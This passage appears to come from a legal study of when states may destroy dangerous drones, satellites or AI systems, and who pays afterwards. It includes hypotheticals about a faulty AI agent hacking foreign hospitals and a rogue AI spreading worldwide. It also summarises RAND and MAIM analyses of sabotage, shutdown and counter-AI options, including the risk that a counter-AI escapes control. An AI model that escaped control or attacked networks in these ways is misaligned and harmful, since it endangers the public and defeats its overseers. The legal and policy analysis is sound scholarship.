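2. The peril must be grave and imminent. In the Danube case the court said that a merely possible danger is not enough, although a distant one can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive.
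3. The act must be the only way to protect that interest. If another lawful way exists, the plea fails, even if the alternative costs more.
4. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community as a whole.
5. The obligation that the state breaks must not itself rule out necessity. Some treaties on the conduct of war do so.
6. The state must not have contributed to the situation. The Commission's commentary confines this to substantial contributions, since most states contribute a little to their own emergencies.

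A state that pleads necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions, and it must prove the facts that excuse it. The plea also lasts only as long as the danger. *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes necessity as a breach of an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State". Comparing the danger to each state is easy for the Torrey Canyon, because Britain's beaches were at risk and Liberia stood to lose only a wreck. It is much harder when destroying a system would also harm people in the country where it is located.

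### Weapons against civil aircraft

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into prohibited airspace through a navigational error, and killed all 269 people aboard. In May 1984 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, agreed to add Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The article bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. A state that intercepts an aircraft must not endanger the aircraft or the people on board. The article leaves rights under the UN Charter unchanged, including self-defence. It took effect in 1998, and 156 states had joined it by February 2024.

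Kurtpınar and Scott (2024) argue in *The legality of countering potential threats posed by drones* that the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft also protects uncrewed ones. An ICAO manual states this too, and the Chicago Convention has an article on pilotless aircraft, so its drafters plainly regarded them as aircraft. On this reading, a state may fire at a civil drone only in response to an armed attack by another state. Kurtpınar and Scott extend the ban to domestic flights and conclude that most active measures against drones would be illegal if they involve weapons.

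Under one definition, a device is a weapon if it can cause death, damage or destruction. Missiles qualify, and so do microwave beams that burn out a drone's electronics. A device that takes over a drone's controls and lands it safely probably does not qualify. Jammers are harder to classify, because a jammed drone may fly home or fall out of the sky.

The article's purpose counts against this reading. Governments adopted the article because 269 people had died, and its second half concerns the lives of those on board. Kurtpınar and Scott concede that the drafters had crewed aircraft in mind. If the ban covers empty drones on domestic flights, police who shoot down a hobbyist's quadcopter over a stadium break a treaty on international aviation. Germany's § 15a would also authorise a breach whenever soldiers use it against a civil drone that no state has sent. Many countries have passed drone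 laws of this kind, and the later practice of a treaty's members is evidence of how they interpret it. That evidence is weaker for foreign drones, since the laws mostly concern drones flown at home.

The narrower reading is more convincing for an empty drone. However, a pilotless air taxi carrying passengers falls within both the wording and the purpose of Article 3 *bis*, and its passengers should have the same protection as those on a piloted aircraft.

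Even on the wide reading, a state that destroyed a foreign delivery drone about to fall on a crowd could plead necessity. The crowd's lives are an essential interest, and losing one drone does not seriously impair any interest of the state where the drone is registered. That state could reply that Article 3 *bis* mentions only the UN Charter as an exception and so excludes every other excuse. No international court has settled the point.

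Suppose a two-tonne foreign cargo drone has lost its link forty kilometres offshore and is flying towards the coast. The sea is the safest place to bring it down, but the coastal state has no sovereignty in international airspace, and the 1969 Convention does not cover aircraft. Waiting until the drone enters national airspace would strengthen the state's legal position but increase the danger to people. The coastal state should ask the state of registration for permission at once and, if no answer comes in time, rely on necessity. Similarly, the United States could shoot down its own satellite, USA-193, without infringing another state's rights in it, but a state threatened by another state's falling satellite would need consent or an excuse.

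### A dangerous AI system in a foreign data centre

Suppose a company in one country runs an AI agent that, because of a fault, keeps breaking into hospital networks in another. The victim state should first ask the host state, where the company runs the agent, to stop it. The host state may be able to do this quickly, as Anthropic took two models offline within hours of the US order of June 2026. If the host state consents to outside help, Article 20 of the Commission's articles makes that help lawful within the limits of the consent. The victim state will struggle to prove that acting alone was the only way unless it has asked the host state first or can show that there was no time to ask.

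If the host refuses, it may be acting unlawfully. In a 1949 judgment about mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. If the host breaks that duty, the victim state may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the host comply. The victim state could, for example, suspend its obligations under a trade agreement or perhaps disrupt the agent remotely. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force.

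Necessity matters most when the host has done nothing wrong, perhaps because it does not yet know about the fault. A narrow remote operation that stopped only the agent might then satisfy Article 25, if hospitals could not protect themselves by disconnecting. Cutting power to the whole data centre would be much harder to excuse, since the host's own hospitals and banks might rely on the same machines. The victim would also have to show that stopping this copy would help, because the agent may be running elsewhere. If the victim's government had funded the agent or ignored warnings about it, the host could argue that the victim had contributed to the emergency.

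Governments disagree about when a remote operation needs a legal excuse. Britain has said since 2018 that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, although it accepts that coercive interference and force are unlawful. France and several other states think that an unauthorised operation with effects on their territory can breach their sovereignty. A small intrusion to stop a faulty agent could therefore be lawful in Britain's view but not in France's.

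### Whether self-defence needs an attack by a state

Bombing the data centre would be a use of force against the host state's territory, which the UN Charter forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an authorisation, so a government that wanted to act quickly would be tempted to claim self-defence.

Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs" but does not specify who must carry out the attack. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the ICJ described an armed attack as an act of a state, through its own forces or armed groups that it sends. The court took a similar view in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, and Kurtpınar and Scott follow it. But the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence after a private group carried out the attacks of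 11 September 2001. Since 2014 several governments have also justified bombing Islamic State in Syria by arguing that the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to stop the group. Other governments reject that theory. Practice since 2001 has probably moved beyond the court's position, but it is hard to say how far.

Even the broader view does not clearly cover a malfunction, because nobody chose the hospitals in the example the way Islamic State chose its victims. In a 2003 case about Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ asked whether the missile and mines that hit ships had been aimed specifically at the United States, which suggests that an armed attack requires someone who intends to hit a target.

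The best argument for extending self-defence to malfunctioning systems involves those that pursue a goal of their own. A system that deliberately shut down a country's power grid and killed thousands of people would be much more like an attacker than a drone with a dead receiver is, and its victims would be no better off than an enemy's. But self-defence would then permit force on the territory of a host that had attacked nobody, based on technical evidence that other states could not easily check. An aggressor could invent that evidence, and an honest government could be mistaken about whether a foreign state was directing the system. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which a simulated US National Security Council committee responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants found that correct attribution was a key need in shaping the international response.

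### Whether necessity can justify force

Article 26 of the Commission's articles rules out necessity as an excuse for breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. Lawyers generally accept that the ban on aggression is such a norm, but they disagree about whether the whole ban on force is. If the whole ban is peremptory, no emergency can excuse a strike on a foreign data centre, but if only the ban on aggression is, a very limited use of force might still be excusable. Roberto Ago, who prepared the Commission's early work on necessity, left that possibility open in 1980.

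Supporters of the second view can cite the Caroline incident of 1837, when British forces crossed into US territory and destroyed an American-owned ship that had been carrying men and supplies to Canadian insurgents. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers usually cite the incident as self-defence, but according to the commentary on Article 25, it really involved necessity, and the law on force was then quite different. That difference makes the precedent much less useful. The Torrey Canyon is also of little help, because Britain bombed a private wreck at sea, not another state's territory.

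Past abuse of the necessity plea supports the strict view. Germany invoked necessity in 1914 to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg, which the commentary calls perhaps the classic case of abuse. A third exception to the ban on force, open to any government that feared a foreign computer system, would invite similar abuse.

The strict view is uncomfortable if destroying an unoccupied server hall is the only way to save thousands of people. They would be left to die to protect the sovereignty of a host state that was probably in danger from the same system. Because of that danger, the host would have its own reasons to consent. The rule would therefore lead to deaths only if the victim's evidence was right and the host refused or could not answer in time. A government that bombed the server hall in those circumstances would have a strong moral case, but its legal case would be very doubtful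 under current law.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect governments to act long before an AI system has malfunctioned. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival powers will sabotage any project that seems about to give one state dominance or to escape that state's control. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no power will risk racing ahead if it knows that the others can disable its project.

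They describe an escalation ladder that runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make the steps of the ladder clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a centre that merely runs consumer services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that such a regime may arise by default, and that the threat alone might lead states to police themselves.

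The proposal has the advantage of requiring neither a treaty nor trust. States have sabotaged one another's weapons programmes before, for example by using the Stuxnet computer worm against Iran's uranium enrichment, so the proposal's prediction of what governments will do may well be right. If fear of sabotage kept a government from training a system it could not control, people everywhere would be safer.

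Most of it would be hard to justify legally. A rival's project that is working as intended is not malfunctioning, and what it may achieve in two years is not an imminent peril. The UN Charter also forbids threats of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ held that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be unlawful. Declaring a readiness to bomb data centres would therefore usually be illegal, even if nobody bombed them.

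Covert sabotage during training may also leave a model with hidden faults. A developer who does not notice them may release it, and the saboteurs would then have helped to cause the kind of accident they meant to prevent. Building data centres in remote places would protect the neighbours from an attack, but not the users, who may depend on the same centre from thousands of kilometres away. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is easy to recognise, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference. A government could therefore mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate.

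### RAND's study of global measures

Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American research institute RAND, considers an even worse case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes that an AI system has spread around the world and poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger, and he examines three things the United States might try alone and at short notice.

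One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. A global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations. Vermeer expects massive collateral damage, especially to power grids, and warns that the detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond in kind. He also doubts that the pulses would reliably disable computers inside buildings, so the system might survive while people lost the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.

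Another option is to shut down the internet. That would disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and industrial controls, and cause massive economic harm if nobody had prepared for it. The shutdown would probably also be incomplete, because the internet has many redundant connections, most of them outside American control. At best, it would contain the system without removing it.

The last option is to release other AI programs that would compete with the rogue system for computing power or find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work and less destructive than the other two, but calls it highly speculative. A program capable of defeating the rogue system might itself escape control.

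Vermeer does not estimate deaths for any of the three options, so nobody can use his study to calculate whether one would save more people than it killed. The nuclear and internet options are hard to justify under the standards of Article V of the 1969 Convention, even against a catastrophe, because they may well fail and would certainly do enormous damage. They would also seriously impair the essential interests of nearly every country, which Article 25 forbids. One could argue that survival is every country's most essential interest, but that argument is persuasive only if officials have good evidence both that the system will otherwise destroy humanity and that the option they choose will stop it. The study gives them little reason to expect that either option would work.

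Vermeer thinks that measures such as cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better when officials know which machines to target. He also recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, since coordinated local action could replace risky action by one country.

### Consent in advance

A treaty could make that planning legally binding. States may consent beforehand to acts that would otherwise wrong them, so they could agree on when one government may disable a system in another's territory. The 1969 Convention is a possible model. It allows intervention only against grave and imminent danger, and it requires states to consult first except in extreme urgency, weigh the three factors in Article V, and pay compensation for damage caused by excessive measures. An AI treaty could start by requiring each country to have a contact who is always on call and has the power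 to order a shutdown. It could allow outside intervention only if that person did not answer or refused without giving reasons, and only through measures the host could later reverse.

Governments would find this much harder to accept than the Convention was in 1969. The Convention applies on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, but data centres stand on national territory and hold secrets that an intervening state could copy. Governments would probably also insist on exempting military systems, which may be among the most dangerous, as they exempted warships in the Convention. An agreement limited to commercial systems would still cover the faulty agent in the hospital example, and it would give the victim state's officials a contact to call before they considered more harmful measures.

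## What is owed to owners, and who answers for a wrong decision

A lawful decision to destroy a dangerous machine can leave an innocent person with a wrecked house. Courts in Britain and the United States have disagreed for well over a century about whether the state must pay for the house, which is a separate question from whether anyone deserves punishment.

### Public necessity

On 24 December 1849, a fire spread through San Francisco. John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, blew up Pascal Surocco's house and store to stop the fire while the owners were still carrying out their goods. They sued him personally and won $7,500, but the California Supreme Court reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

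The judges applied the common-law doctrine of public necessity, under which a person who destroys property to save a community from disaster need not pay for it. Without this doctrine, they said, one stubborn owner could ruin a whole city by refusing to let anyone touch a building that was going to burn anyway. They held that such destruction was not a taking of property for public use, so the state constitution did not require compensation. The owners could have saved more of their goods if Geary had waited, but the judges denied compensation for those goods too, because such delays would often make the demolition useless.

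Geary still had to show that the demolition was necessary, and the fire's arrival at the site within minutes proved that it was. The judges said that anyone who destroys a building without "apparent or actual necessity" commits trespass. They admitted that their rule could cause hardship and hoped the legislature would provide for compensation.

Another owner whose building the magistrate blew up in the same fire had a better argument, because referees in *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850) had found that the fire would not inevitably have destroyed the building. He still lost his suit against the city, as the court recalled a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*.

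American courts are stricter with people who damage another's property to save their own than with people who do so to protect the public. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their steamship tied to a dock during a storm. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought this sensible but made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock, much as § 904 of the German Civil Code would. It is odd that an owner is compensated when his loss benefits one shipping company but not when it benefits a whole city.

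In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations near Rangoon the day before the Japanese occupied the city. In *Burmah Oil Company (Burma Trading) Limited v Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government had to compensate the owner. The government had acted under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown still holds without a statute. The judges made an exception for battle damage, which includes deliberate destruction during fighting. Lord Reid relied on Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, who distinguished deliberate precautions from damage that the state cannot avoid.

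The UK Parliament's *War Damage Act 1965* undid the company's victory by abolishing the common-law right to compensation for such losses, including past ones. The act covers only damage lawfully caused by the Crown during a war or in contemplation of one, so that right may survive in peacetime. It would rarely help a drone owner, because British police act against drones under statute and the prerogative is available only where no statute applies.

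Vattel's distinction would also give officials a bad incentive when a drone is out of control. Shooting it down over farmland ten minutes before it reaches a town is a precaution, while shooting it down in the last seconds looks unavoidable. If the state paid only for precautions, it would save money by waiting until firing was more dangerous. It should pay on the same terms in both cases.

### Property that the police destroy

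The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this covers homes and shops that police wreck while pursuing a suspect. Their rulings are the closest American guide to who would pay if police damaged a house while bringing down a drone.

In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), police had made a family's Colorado home uninhabitable while trying to remove an armed shoplifting suspect. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Fifth Amendment did not entitle the family to compensation. It reasoned that the amendment requires compensation when the government uses eminent domain, its power to acquire property, but not when it uses the police power, its general power to protect the public.

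In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), the Fifth Circuit rejected such a broad rule but reached the same result. A fugitive who had kidnapped a fifteen-year-old girl hid in Vicki Baker's house in Texas. After he released the girl, police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house and blew in the doors. A jury awarded Baker nearly $60,000. The appeals court reversed the award because the destruction had been "objectively necessary" in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. Elrod and Oldham (2024), two judges who wanted the full court to rehear the case, called this necessity exception "novel".

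The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal in *Baker v. City of McKinney*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2024), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, explained why the older precedents did not settle the case. They concerned property whose loss was inevitable, such as a building in the path of a fire or oil depots that an enemy was about to capture. Destroying Baker's house was necessary, but its loss was not otherwise inevitable. If the city had demolished the house to build a park, it would have had to pay Baker.

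In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the Ninth Circuit sided with the Fifth Circuit. An armed fugitive had thrown Carlos Pena out of his print shop and barricaded himself inside. After thirteen hours, police fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, roof and windows, then found that the man had escaped. Pena put the damage at more than $60,000 and accepted that the officers had acted reasonably. The court held that no taking occurs when officers act reasonably "in the necessary defense of public safety". It relied partly on a 1788 ruling about flour that the revolutionary authorities had removed to keep it from the British, and on Vattel's warning that a state that repaid every such loss would soon exhaust its finances.

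The New Republic objects that the judges applied wartime rules to ordinary policing. The objection is fair, at least to Vattel's warning, because a large city can afford to repair a print shop. The Institute for Justice's *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026) found that governments often refuse to pay even though they easily could, though the institute represented Pena and is not neutral. Sotomayor notes that home insurance generally excludes damage by the government, so an owner may have no other source of compensation.

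On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Pena's case. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reports that the Court also turned away Amy Hadley. Police had filled her Indiana home with tear gas after wrongly tracing a fugitive to her internet address. Sotomayor and Gorsuch again called the issue an "open question". But in May 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld a judgment for Baker under the Texas constitution, which can require payment even when the police have acted properly.

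### Three owners

The owner of the faulty machine has the weakest claim. In *Surocco*, the court treated a house that spreads fire as a nuisance that people may remove, and a drone falling towards a town is a clearer nuisance. If the drone was about to crash anyway, its owner lost little when it was shot down. The claim is much stronger if officials misjudged the danger or caused it themselves, for example by jamming a working drone. German police law broadly follows this approach. People responsible for a danger bear their own loss, while someone who only seemed responsible can usually claim compensation, unless they caused the false impression.

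The owner of a house hit by debris has the strongest claim. Like Baker's house, the family home in Wyryki that a stray missile damaged would not have been destroyed anyway. Yet an American court that followed *Pena* might still refuse compensation, and it might also ask whether officials foresaw the damage. The Ninth Circuit cites a case in which beekeepers lost because a county spraying against mosquitoes had neither intended nor foreseen the death of their bees. That argument would be open only to police who had not mapped the likely debris before firing, so courts should also ask what those police ought to have foreseen. In Britain, Parliament made the Crown liable in 1947 for its servants' torts, much as a private employer is. That would help a householder if the crew had aimed carelessly, but not if they had taken proper care.

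Space law protects householders better. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was at fault. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million. The convention does not cover a launching state's own citizens, but governments that shoot down a drone could apply the same principle by paying the householder at once, then recovering the money from the drone's operator if the operator was to blame.

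A business that relied on an AI system has the hardest claim to assess. When Legion lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it lost a service rather than physical property. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output, so a customer could not get the cheap steel it had contracted to buy. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and so owed the customer nothing. Most customers of a suspended AI model would probably lose for the same reason.

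That result is defensible on practical grounds. Losses from a shutdown could spread through thousands of businesses, and a government that expected to pay for all of them might leave a dangerous system running. Customers can also arrange backups or insurance more easily than a householder can prepare for a missile. But they cannot protect themselves well against an order that should never have been made, so if a court finds the order unlawful, the state should pay at least their direct losses.

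### Justified acts and excused acts

Criminal lawyers distinguish justified acts from excused ones. The law permits a justified act in the circumstances, and other people may help with it. The law does not blame a person for an excused act, but the act is still wrong and unlawful, so a superior may not order it and its victims may resist.

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Destroying an empty drone to save a crowd easily meets that test, but killing innocent people does not. In a model answer from Freie Universität Berlin, someone steers an aircraft with three passengers into the sea because landing it would kill people at an airport. The act is not justified, because § 34 does not allow weighing lives against lives, so the remaining question is whether the person has an excuse.

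Section 35 excuses people who act to save themselves, a relative or someone else close to them. It does not cover a fighter pilot who shoots down an airliner to save strangers in a stadium. German writers therefore discuss an excuse beyond statute, the *übergesetzlicher entschuldigender Notstand*. This excuse goes back to doctors who took part in the Nazi killing of psychiatric patients and said they had given up some patients to save others. The Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht's *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand* explains that Section 35 could not cover the doctors because the patients were not close to them, and that the wider excuse mainly removes this restriction. It accepts the extension only if preventing crime does not require punishing such people.

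A pilot's lawyer could argue that hardly anyone will face the same choice, so a conviction would deter nobody. The prosecution could reply that an acquittal would encourage the next pilot, and that the people aboard the airliner had as much right to the law's protection as the crowd. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether such a pilot would be criminally liable, so a pilot would find out only at trial.

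The excuse is much less convincing when a government plans to rely on it. In 2007 Franz Josef Jung, then defence minister, said he would order a shootdown if there were no other way to protect the public, and cited this form of necessity. An association of fighter crews advised pilots to refuse such an order. They had good reason, because an excuse that might protect a minister would not make his order lawful. An excuse announced in advance also works much like the permission the court had struck down.

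American law is more willing to justify such a killing. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many states have partly adopted, contains a choice-of-evils defence in section 3.02. It applies on these conditions:

1. The person believes the act is necessary to avoid harm to themselves or someone else.
2. That harm is greater than the harm the criminal law seeks to prevent by forbidding the act.
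3. The law does not already provide for the specific situation, and the legislature has not plainly ruled the defence out.

The Code's official commentary gives the example of someone who breaches a dike to save a town, knowing no other way to save it, and floods a farm, killing the people there. Under the commentary, the act is justified because it saves more innocent lives than it takes. On that reasoning, an American state court could find a shootdown justified, while a German court could at most excuse it.

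The last condition could defeat the defence in a drone case. A prosecutor could argue that an untrained officer who fires is overriding Congress's decision to let only trained officers bring down drones. The officer's best reply is that Congress was regulating routine policing and did not mean to let a crowd die when no trained officer was present. Federal courts are not bound by the Code, and it is unclear how far they would accept either argument.

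### Destroying a harmless system

Suppose an officer orders the destruction of a drone that turns out to have been landing safely. Under the Model Penal Code, the officer keeps the defence if the mistake was honest, but an officer who was careless in judging the need can still be guilty of an offence that requires only carelessness.

Civil law has sometimes been harsher on private people. According to *American Print Works v Lawrence* (1847), a New Jersey case about another building destroyed to stop a fire, a citizen who was wrong about the necessity could be liable, but a statute protected certain named officers by making their judgement conclusive. In *Burmah Oil*, Lord Upjohn thought the private right to pull down a neighbour's house was at least obsolescent, since a court would say that the person who did it "ought to have dialled 999". Someone who shoots down a drone that is still minutes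 away should expect a court to say the same.

Making an officer's judgement conclusive protects her from being sued, but it leaves the owner of a harmless machine without compensation. It would be fairer if the state paid whenever the machine was harmless, and the officer was personally liable only if she had been dishonest or seriously careless, for instance by not telephoning an operator whose number she had. Requiring proof of blame before payment gives the agency a reason to deny the mistake and its staff a reason to hide it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability.

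### Failing to act

Officials can also cause deaths by failing to act. A methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger about two years earlier, and the authorities had done too little. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had breached its duty to protect life.

The Court also criticised the criminal proceedings, which imposed trivial fines on two mayors for neglecting their duties but held no one responsible for the deaths. It said that prosecution may be required when officials knew of a danger to life and ignored it, but distinguished this from an error of judgement or carelessness. An officer who waits two minutes too long because she misreads a drone's course has made an error of judgement. A ministry's conduct is closer to that of the mayors if it has known for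 years that heavy drones lose their links over a city and has bought nothing that can stop them.

In Germany, an officer with a legal duty to avert a danger can be guilty of homicide for failing to do so. That duty covers only lawful measures, so a pilot could not be convicted for failing to shoot down an airliner full of passengers. But if an empty drone killed someone, an officer who could safely have brought it down and did not try could be convicted.

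American courts mostly recognise no duty to protect, so an official there may think it legally safer to wait. European officials can be at fault whether they act or wait. Written criteria for firing would help in both systems, because an officer could defend a decision to fire or not by showing what she knew and which rule she followed.

### Evidence and investigation

Geary could prove that Surocco's house was doomed because the fire burned past the place where it had stood. An officer who destroys a drone has no such proof, since nobody can see where it would have gone. Investigators have to reconstruct its likely path from radar tracks, fuel records and the last data it transmitted. Without these records, neither the state nor the owner can show whether firing was necessary.

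Destruction can also hide the original fault. An explosion may break the part that had failed, or damage healthy parts so badly that investigators cannot tell which failed first. Nobody established which part had failed in the Hellcat incident, so the Navy could not be sure what to repair. SpaceOne could work out from flight data that its first Kairos rocket had been healthy when it destroyed itself. Operators of heavy drones should also have to send flight data to the ground continuously and keep it.

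The people who hold the evidence may have reasons to suppress it. After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders, and their government kept this secret for about nine years. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, could not complete its investigation until 1993, after Russia handed over the tapes. If officials lose or withhold records that only they had, a court should be ready to infer that the records would have counted against them.

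For an AI system, the most important evidence is the model's weights, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve after an emergency order. With the weights, investigators can run the model again and see whether the fault recurs. They also need the instructions it received, the tools it could use and logs of what it did, because a model can give different answers to the same question and may misbehave only in a particular setting. Deleting a dangerous model's weights would make these tests impossible, but investigators can run the model on isolated machines instead. The logs may contain patients' records or other private data, which also need protection.

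Under ICAO's rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the state where a civil aircraft accident happens normally investigates it. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, so that pilots and engineers will speak openly. The rules cover uncrewed aircraft only if they have official design or operating approval, which excludes most hobby drones. No comparable international rules exist for AI systems.

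A safety investigation cannot replace a legal one when someone has died. Under European human rights law, the investigators must be independent of the people involved and able to identify who was responsible. An air force should therefore not investigate its own shot alone, nor an AI company its own model. Both will have to help because they know the equipment best, but an outside body should receive its own copy of the records before anyone repairs the machine, retrains the model or clears the wreckage.
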